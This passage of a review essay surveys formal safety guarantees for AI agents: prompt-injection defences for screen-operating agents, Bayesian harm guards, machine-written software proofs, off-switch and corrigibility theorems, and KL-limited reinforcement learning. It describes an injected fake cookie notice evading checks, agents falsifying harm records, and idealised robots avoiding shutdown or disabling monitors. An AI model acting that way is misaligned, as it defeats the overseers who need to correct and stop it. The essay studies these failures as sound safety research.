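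This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program in advance that covers many possible screens. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's headline figure, 57 per cent of performance retained, is for five attempts.

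Control-flow integrity still holds here, but it protects less. A plan might include a step that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like such a notice, and the agent clicked on it, as the plan allowed, and went to the attacker's site. A policy can restrict a tool that sends email, but a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch these attacks by comparing the picture with the page's code and by using a second model, but found attacks that got past both checks.

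### A guard that weighs several theories

A shield needs a correct world model from the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) allowed the world model to contain probabilities, but engineers still had to know the model in advance. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a guard that considers many theories of the world and learns from data which are plausible.

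The guard gives each theory a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the observation's probability under that theory, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. When the agent proposes an action, the guard calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory and takes the highest. If that probability exceeds a chosen limit, the guard blocks the action.

To find the plausible theories, the guard ranks them by weight. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are three theories about the pump in the small tank:

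| Theory | Weight | Probability of overflow if the valve opens | Share of the combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | 0.1 |

With α = 0.2, only A and B are plausible, and the guard uses 5 per cent. With α = 0.05, C is also plausible, and the guard uses 40 per cent. The weighted average of all three is 6.1 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the guard blocks the action only when α = 0.05.

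Let P* be the weight of the true theory before any observations. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/P*, the guard never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. If the three theories started with equal weights, this probability is at least 85 per cent for α = 0.05 and 40 per cent for α = 0.2. The proof works because the true theory rarely loses much weight. The reciprocal of its weight never rises on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below a fraction δ of P* is at most δ.

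The theorem requires the true theory to be among those considered. If the new pump behaves in a way that no theory describes, P* is zero and there is no guarantee. Designers can include more theories, but each then starts with less weight on average, so they have to choose a smaller α to keep the same guarantee. With a smaller α, unlikely theories can block more actions.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 rounds. The agent earns rewards, but a reward above a certain size causes an explosion and ends the game. The guard starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values,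 it did about as well as a guard that uses the weighted average. In this game, the guard was therefore of little use except at settings where the guarantee was weak or absent.

The limit also applies to each action separately, so risk accumulates over many actions. Even a guard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent, because 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each have a combined risk of about 93 per cent.

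The guard learns about harm from records, which an agent might falsify. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both stay plausible, so the guard can block a first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, the false records will favour the wrong theory.

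Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for theories about the real world, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. A guard that was adequate for one agent could then fail with a more capable one, so the guarantee would depend on the model inside.

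### Which replacements each guarantee survives

| Guarantee | Holds after replacing | Can fail after |
|---|---|---|
| Shield: the specification is never violated | The learner or its training method | A change in the surroundings beyond the world model, such as a stronger pump |
| CaMeL: untrusted text can't add tool calls to the plan | Either language model, if the planner is not malicious | Connecting several agents, or an error in the interpreter |
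| LLMbda: secrets can't influence public results, except through whether a run finishes | The model or the agent's program | Using a model with a hidden memory, or labelling a tool's data wrongly |
| Bayesian guard: the risk of an action is not underestimated, with a stated probability | The agent, if the theories cover its behaviour and the calculation is exact | A change that no theory describes, or approximation errors that a new agent exploits |

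The condition about the agent's behaviour arises because the theories Bengio and colleagues consider predict the sequence of observations, including the agent's actions. If every theory predicts those actions in the same way, these predictions do not affect the theories' weights.

Replacing a model can leave a guarantee intact but change how useful the system is. Foerster and colleagues tried three models for reading the screen, and the share of 60 tasks completed within five attempts varied only from 65.0 to 68.3 per cent. The choice of planner mattered more. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and Grok-4, the next best of nine planners, completed 10. Weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens, so their programs failed more often, though they were just as well protected from injected instructions.

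## Machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries

The guards that enforce a safety guarantee are ordinary programs, and a bug in one can undo the guarantee, as the labelling errors in CaMeL's interpreter did. Engineers have long known how to prove ordinary software correct, but few could afford it. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs.

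### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The effort that such proofs take is usually compared with that for seL4, an operating-system core, or kernel, that people verified by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes seL4, whose proof dates from 2009, as the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with a formal proof. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the 200,000-line proof. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, so each line needed about 23 lines of proof.

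Anthropic and Theorem took a few weeks to produce proofs for 239 test programs from the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are written for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts their total length at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, which is closer to OpenNET's figure.

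The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash, so these figures don't show how much less work a proof like seL4's now takes. Theorem provides a closer comparison. In February 2026, it used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and verify the translation. People spent about two days on it, and Theorem estimates the same work would have taken one person 2.75 years by hand. However, a textbook is much easier material than an operating system.

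Machine-written proofs also take substantial computing. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. It produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of words a language model generates one at a time. The finished proof has 13 million lines, which averages about 460 tokens per line, including failed attempts. Proofs about software may need more or fewer.

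### How a test becomes a theorem

The 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has to write a small test program that passes the bytes it receives to one part of the library, called the entry point.

Each test program already implies a specification, because no input should make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement of roughly this form:

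for every input x shorter than 64 megabytes, program P exits normally when it runs on x.

A crash would violate the statement. So would a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the space reserved for some data, or the failure of a check that the programmers wrote into the code. A fuzzer can't try every input, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

A proof can cover every possible run of a program by using an invariant for each loop. The world model describes how each machine instruction changes the processor's registers and memory.

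Suppose a library reads two pieces of text from a file and copies both into a space of 1,000 bytes. The file gives their lengths, a and b, as 32-bit numbers, and the program checks that a + b is at most 1,000 before copying. To prove that both pieces fit, one has to derive a ≤ 1,000 from this check. That would be trivial in ordinary arithmetic, but 32-bit addition keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32. If a is 4,294,967,295 and b is 2, the sum is 1, so the check passes and the program starts copying over four billion bytes into the space.

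The attempted proof fails at this step, and the numbers that make it fail give an input that triggers the bug. If the two lengths were random, about one file in 4.3 million would trigger the bug, so a million random tests would probably miss it. Real fuzzers use better methods than random selection. Checking first that a ≤ 1,000 and then that b ≤ 1,000 − a fixes the bug, and the proof then succeeds.

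According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They include both memory and logic errors, among them a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic writes that some had gone unnoticed for years.

A proof can get stuck even when the program has no bug, because the prover may have failed to find the right invariant or the specification may forbid something harmless. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the targets Claude couldn't prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

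Claude also proved some stronger properties. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a standard method of compressing data, follows the published description of the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. A proof can only compare the interpreter with a written description of how CPython behaves, and that description could be wrong. In a check on 1.7 million random programs, the results matched CPython's in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs involved known edge cases.

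### Machine code and the proof checker

The original seL4 proof was about the C code, so it relied on the compiler to translate that code correctly. Claude's proofs are about the compiled instructions. Keles prefers this because compilers have many bugs that a proof about the source code can't detect, and because each programming language needs its own mathematical description, while programs in all of them compile to the same kind of machine code. Developers also don't have to rewrite old libraries in a language designed for verification.

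This makes the proof much longer, but no person has to read it. Rocq's kernel, the core program that checks each step, accepts or rejects it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models, because a model that writes nonsense just has to try again. People still have to trust the kernel, the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and the statement of the theorem.

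These parts are small compared with the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind, in which AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. People therefore need to trust only about one line in 250, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4.

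The checker itself can have errors, such as the flaw that let an agent prove "False" in Lean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude had proved the theorem as mathematicians state it and not an easier one with the same name. Most software has no standard statement to compare against, so people have to read the specification and judge whether it matches what they meant.

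Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a fuzzing test of a verified version of zlib written in Lean. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to cover the runtime too.

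### Moving to another processor or version

The guarantee for the 123 libraries holds in a simplified environment. Each program runs alone in a single thread (it does one thing at a time) and has a fixed amount of memory. It is statically linked, so all the code it uses is in one file. The processor is a RISC-V design, and a mathematical description replaces Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. The guarantee also doesn't cover any functions that the test programs never call, or any bugs that give a wrong answer without a crash.

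Few people use the libraries in this form. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's own remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Claude's proofs also cover programs that use musl, a small C library (the code for basic jobs such as comparing text), while most Linux systems use the larger glibc.

Leip's team at the security company Zellic, with its partner V12, spent about six weeks building a Lean model for x86 processors and glibc. Before its own code begins, a simple program executes about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version of glibc the team had to analyse.

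Zellic and V12 then proved that whenever one small program gets past its start-up phase, it ends in a specified way. The theorem does not rule out a crash during start-up. It also assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, because glibc uses different versions of its functions on different chips. The theorem therefore may not cover the program even on another x86 processor.

An update to the compiler causes a similar problem. A theorem about machine code covers one sequence of instructions, and a new compiler may produce a different sequence from the same source. A proof about the source code would survive this change if the new compiler is correct, as Leroy proved CompCert to be. Working on machine code does, however, remove the need to trust the compiler.

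| Change | What engineers can keep | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler or settings | Specification, models of the processor and Linux, results about functions with unchanged instructions | Proofs about the functions that changed |
| Updated library | The same | Proofs about the changed functions and any that relied on their old behaviour |
| Another C library | Models of the processor and Linux, most results about the library's own functions | Proofs about start-up and basic functions |
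| Dynamic linking | Model of the processor, results about single functions | Model of how the system loads shared code, and the proof about the whole program |
| Another processor | The meaning of the specification | Model of the processor and every proof about its instructions |

Shared lemmas, intermediate results that many proofs use, reduce this work. In the example with two pieces of text, a lemma could state that the copying routine, given a length n, changes only the n bytes at its destination. If an update enlarges the space to 2,000 bytes and adjusts the check, the lemma still holds and only the argument about the lengths has to be redone. If a new compiler makes the routine copy eight bytes at a time, the lemma needs a new proof, but the proofs that rely on it still hold. In this way the lemma works like an assume-guarantee contract. The lemma must also hold if the routine moves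 to another address, since even a small edit can shift all the code after it.

Programs that use the same compiled C library can share lemmas about it, so the first proof takes more work than later ones. The software that coordinated Claude's agents on Fermat's Last Theorem similarly stored a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse one another's results. It also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which saved computing time.

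Proof repair means adapting an old proof to a changed program. An AI agent can run the old proof through the checker, see where it fails and rewrite those parts. The agent doesn't have to identify which parts the change affects, because the checker rejects whatever no longer works. Repair can't help if the update has introduced a bug. After a large change, it may also be slower than starting again, as with IVAN's reuse of case splits. Starting again also becomes more acceptable as proofs take less work to produce.

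Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote. It supports six processor designs, and the language models write and verify separate machine-level code for each one. If such a library had 50 algorithms, it would need 50 specifications and six processor models, but 300 programs and 300 proofs. Adding a seventh processor would require one more processor model, 50 more programs and 50 more proofs, but the algorithm specifications would stay the same.

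The proofs cover running time as well as results. Each program must be constant-time, which means its running time can't reveal a secret key. CompCert's guarantee about observable behaviour doesn't include this property, so a program proved constant-time in its source code might not be constant-time once compiled. Verification also lets the developers optimise the code as aggressively as they like, because the proof fails if an optimisation changes the result.

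### Different meanings of "formally verified"

Keles objects to calling any software "formally verified" without saying which properties were proved. He prefers "formally verifying X properties of Y". The projects above show how much verification claims differ.

| Project | Property | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The kernel does what its specification requires | C source code |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes | RISC-V machine code |
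| Leip | Every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way | One x86 program |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's protocol has properties such as authentication, and a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages | Unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM |
| Verified Garbage | Each algorithm computes the right result in constant time | Machine code for six processor designs |

Keles argues that people used to accept the short form for seL4 and CompCert. They assumed that the proven properties were not trivial, because the field held verification work to a high standard and researchers' reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed these systems closely and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than specialists can review as closely. He points out that people can check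 a bug report by reproducing the bug, whereas one mistake in a definition may invalidate a claim about every input.

Such mistakes are common even in work by specialists. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three sets of AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of problems that tests whether AI can write verified programs. The audit found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's developers had accepted all of these specifications.

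In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but Ammann expects the same shift in ARIA's programme. The OSS-Fuzz tests partly avoid the problem because "does not crash" is easy to define and the specifications come from existing tests. However, not crashing is a weak property, since a program that exits at once on every input would satisfy it.

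### Securing the software that runs a model

Language models depend on much ordinary software, and parts of it are suitable for proofs of this kind. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models. It involves researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, and ARIA funds it through the Safeguarded AI programme. When several customers' requests share one graphics processor, a flaw could expose one customer's data to another, and a crash could cut off everyone who depends on the service. Engineers can specify both failures without defining harm in the physical world.

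In June 2026, the American research institute RAND published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), which examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July 2026, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, proofs will probably secure a large share of the vulnerable components but won't remove every risk. One reason it gives for formal verification is that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, so the barriers around them should hold whatever the agents try.

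A proof about serving software treats the model's weights as data. If the proof covers all weights of a given format and size, developers can replace the model without a new proof, as they can behind a shield. But the software would run a deceptive model as reliably as an honest one, and implementing the network's rounded arithmetic correctly doesn't make the model's answers true or harmless.

Verified code can still make a dangerous model easier to contain. An agent that looks for a memory error in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, won't find one if a proof rules out such errors and the real machine matches the proof's assumptions. But a proof that the package registry never crashes would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Stopping them would have required someone to think of specifying which requests the registry may send.

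## Idealised agents proved to defer to people

Some researchers try to prove that an agent itself is corrigible, rather than verifying the software around it. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

The proofs concern idealised agents, which always choose the action that best serves a precisely defined goal, given their beliefs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to this way of choosing. Even for idealised agents, the guarantee of deference often fails when one assumption changes.

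### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot deciding whether to take an action. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U. The person knows U, and allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

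Deferring is therefore worth the larger of U, the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. It is at least as good as either alternative for every U, so it is also at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

The proof works because the person's decision depends on U. If the robot believed the off switch was pressed at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

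People also make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the person deciding whether to allow it makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Acting without deferring has an expected value of −2 and switching off has a value of 0, so deferring is the best option if e is below 3/7.

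| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 3/7 (43%) |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 2/11 (18%) |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2/101 (2%) |

Above the limit, the robot in the first row switches itself off, which is harmless but useless, and the robots in the other two rows act without asking. A more confident robot thus tolerates fewer human errors. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

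They also derive a formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²·s − |μ|·c,

where s measures how strongly the person's approval depends on U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

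The formula suggests that making the robot less certain would make it defer more readily, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty also makes it choose worse proposals, and this loss grows with the number of actions available.

The theorem also assumes that asking the person does not lower utility. In the second row of the table, deferring to a perfect person is worth 9 and acting is worth 7, so the robot would act alone if each question lowered utility by more than 2. The theorem further assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

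### A mistake in the robot's code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops the assumption that the robot has correct beliefs about what people might want. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than the safe action's value of 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

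The person then loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't expect to benefit from using the robot, whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better under either possibility and so ignores the order.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey every shutdown order. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid situations in which the order would reach it, if it can. Engineers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots would shut down too. They could instead match the reward the robot expects from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if it increases the reward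 even slightly, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

Milli and colleagues earlier proposed that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts the person's orders badly. Carey replies that the robot could pass this test even if it can't distinguish shutting down from some harmful action. It may predict every order "correctly" and then always take the harmful action.

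He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously and that works even if much of the remaining code is wrong. Machine-written proofs make such a module more feasible than it was in 2017. But the robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and a proof about the module's code doesn't establish that. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) addresses this incentive with a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function. Holtman's proof covers agents of any ability, so it would still apply if a more capable agent replaced the original, but it assumes that no force in the agent's surroundings is strong enough to break the layer.

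### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person rational and the robot's goal correct. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

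| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, the user can infer from being asked that the code is new.

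Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can send the user everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, small improvements in the user's information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

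Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A better dashboard or a wider message channel can therefore mean the proof no longer applies, even though it can't lower the value the person and assistant achieve with the best policies.

Although these policies are by definition best for the user, Garber and colleagues see reason to worry about them because the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the user cares about. In that case, an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff could do harm. They leave open how often their examples would arise in practice.

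### Agents that may not want to learn

The off-switch theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth questions three premises behind the comparison: that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that it learns the person's actual preferences.

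An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes doesn't maximise expected utility, and it may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way. An agent that doubts it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information. Neth thinks realistic agents should have such doubts, because exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems can malfunction.

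He questions the third premise with the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to the user is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But the user's answer might be misleading, because they misspoke, lied or were mistaken about their own wishes. If the probability of this is ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

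This is the same effect as in the table of error rates, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for people making mistakes. Neth adds that deferring is different from learning. An assistant that could hear the user's answer and still choose freely would never do worse by listening, but it might ignore the answer. With ε at 2 per cent, for example, it would book the hotel whatever the user said.

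Neth accepts that an assistant with reasonable initial beliefs should overrule an answer that is probably wrong. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the assistant's initial beliefs correctly, which is presumably as hard. Such cases may be rare, but Neth argues that misleading signals are common and that one irreversible action could be catastrophic. His examples refute the claim that such agents always defer, though they don't show how often real agents would fail to defer.

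According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), an agent that infers a person's goal from their choices can remain unsure of it, even when the person behaves honestly, if every action that suits the goal also suits another goal.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove AI beneficial must choose between strong assumptions about the agent, which give strong theorems that may not apply to real systems, and weak assumptions, which apply widely but prove little. Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

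### Rewarding deference directly

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent a reward for deferring that outweighs everything else, instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, shown here with example weights that meet his conditions.

| Term | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it | 7 |
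| Access to the switch | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0, minus a measure of the agent's impact on other goals | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary reward, here from −1 to 1 | 1 |

Suppose caution is either 0 or −1. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 7 = 14 on the first term. It can gain at most 13 on the others: 8 from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from the task. Waiting therefore always scores at least 1 higher. Lying loses 8 and gains at most 5, a net loss of at least 3. A high-impact choice loses 3 and gains at most 2, a net loss of at least 1.

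Nayebi's first theorem states that, in a single step, such an agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. Only then does it pursue the task. The theorem holds whatever the person and the agent know, so the information changes studied by Garber and colleagues don't affect it, and neither do human errors. It also covers any new task reward within the same range. The example weights leave enough slack for task rewards strictly between −1.5 and 1.5. At 1.5, two of the margins fall to zero.

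The agent is less useful because it waits for approval before every action, however trivial. Waiting also doesn't ensure a good result, as Nayebi shows with an overseer who approves everything, including harmful actions. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume that the overseer stops every action that looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

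His second theorem allows for imperfect learning. Let ε be the planner's shortfall from the best possible total plus four times the largest error in the learned reward. The probability of a violation in one step is then at most

ε·(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are the three margins. With margins of 1, 3 and 1, the factor is about 2.33, so an ε of 0.005 allows a violation probability of up to 1.2 per cent.

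Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be bounded in every possible history. A network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a rare input. Developers would need a worst-case bound on the error in the learned reward, which today's verifiers can't prove for large language models. Nayebi's view that the remaining work is ordinary machine-learning work on data and evaluation therefore seems too optimistic.

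### Why fixed weights can fail over time

Weights that work for one step may fail over several. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 2 and can increase the task reward by at most 1 per step. Over one step, the agent complies because a violation would lose it at least 1 overall. But if one violation, such as disabling a monitor, increases the task reward by 1 in each of three steps, the agent commits it because the gain of 3 exceeds the penalty of 2.

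Many agents discount future rewards, multiplying a reward's value by a fraction γ for each step of delay. The violation then gives the agent more total reward if 1 + γ + γ² is greater than 2, which is true for any γ above about 0.62.

Nayebi's third theorem, which covers several steps, excludes such cases by requiring each margin to be greater than

2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max is the largest total reward possible in one step. This is the most that all later steps together could change the agent's total. It includes the safety terms, because an agent might commit one violation now to avoid several later.

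The condition is very hard to meet. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when caution is 0 or −1, but the ranking of the weights imposes a stricter limit. The margin for caution is smaller than the weight on caution, while B_max is more than four times that weight, because the three terms ranked above caution all have larger weights. Therefore γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, and would be useless for long-term planning.

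For larger γ, Nayebi suggests reward clipping, which means capping rewards at set upper and lower limits. He doesn't give a rule for this, and clipping each step's total to the same range isn't enough. If every total lies between −c and c, a violation can lower its own step's total by at most 2c, while later steps can change the discounted sum by up to 2cγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2c whenever γ is 1/2 or more.

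The permitted error also shrinks quickly with the number of steps. A violation far in the future barely affects the discounted total, so even a nearly perfect planner might commit one. With γ = 0.05, the permitted error falls about twentyfold for each additional step. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit over several steps is weaker still, because it requires every safe history to have the maximum possible task reward and permits no error.

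*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives an independent example of the weighting problem. A simulated "child" agent receives an ordinary reward and a reward for care, and a "mother" can interrupt it. The child can switch her off in one step, which ends all interruptions. In the training world, it does so if the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the ordinary reward. A designer who increases the ordinary reward therefore has to increase the reward for care as well.

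If an attacker can rewrite the agent, whether it will ever violate these rules is undecidable in general, so Nayebi proposes simulating a limited number of steps. His test approves an agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below a quarter. This can work if the agent either always or never breaks the rules within those steps, but an agent that breaks them in 10 per cent of runs would probably pass.

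### Replacing a trusted person with an imitation

Another way to restrain an agent is to limit how far its behaviour can depart from that of someone people trust. Developers do something similar with language models. They train a base model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalising departures from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a limit which works with the real person can fail with a learned imitation. (The first author is Michael Cohen, who also worked on the Bayesian guard described earlier.)

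The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x)·ln(π(x)/β(x)),

where π(x) is the probability that the agent does x, and β(x) is the probability that the person or base model does. The unit is the nat. If a trusted person would never delete a database, β is 0 for that action, and any agent that might delete it has an infinite divergence. Any finite limit therefore rules the action out.

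A learned imitation can't rule out the deletion with the same certainty, because its data don't exclude it. Suppose it gives the deletion a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always deletes the database then has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows it. An agent that earns a reward for the deletion can therefore do it every time, even though the imitation would rarely do it.

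More accurate imitation doesn't necessarily solve this. Training makes the person's divergence from the imitation small, but safety requires the agent's divergence from the person to be small. Cohen and colleagues prove that the person's and the agent's divergences from the imitation can both be arbitrarily close to zero while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

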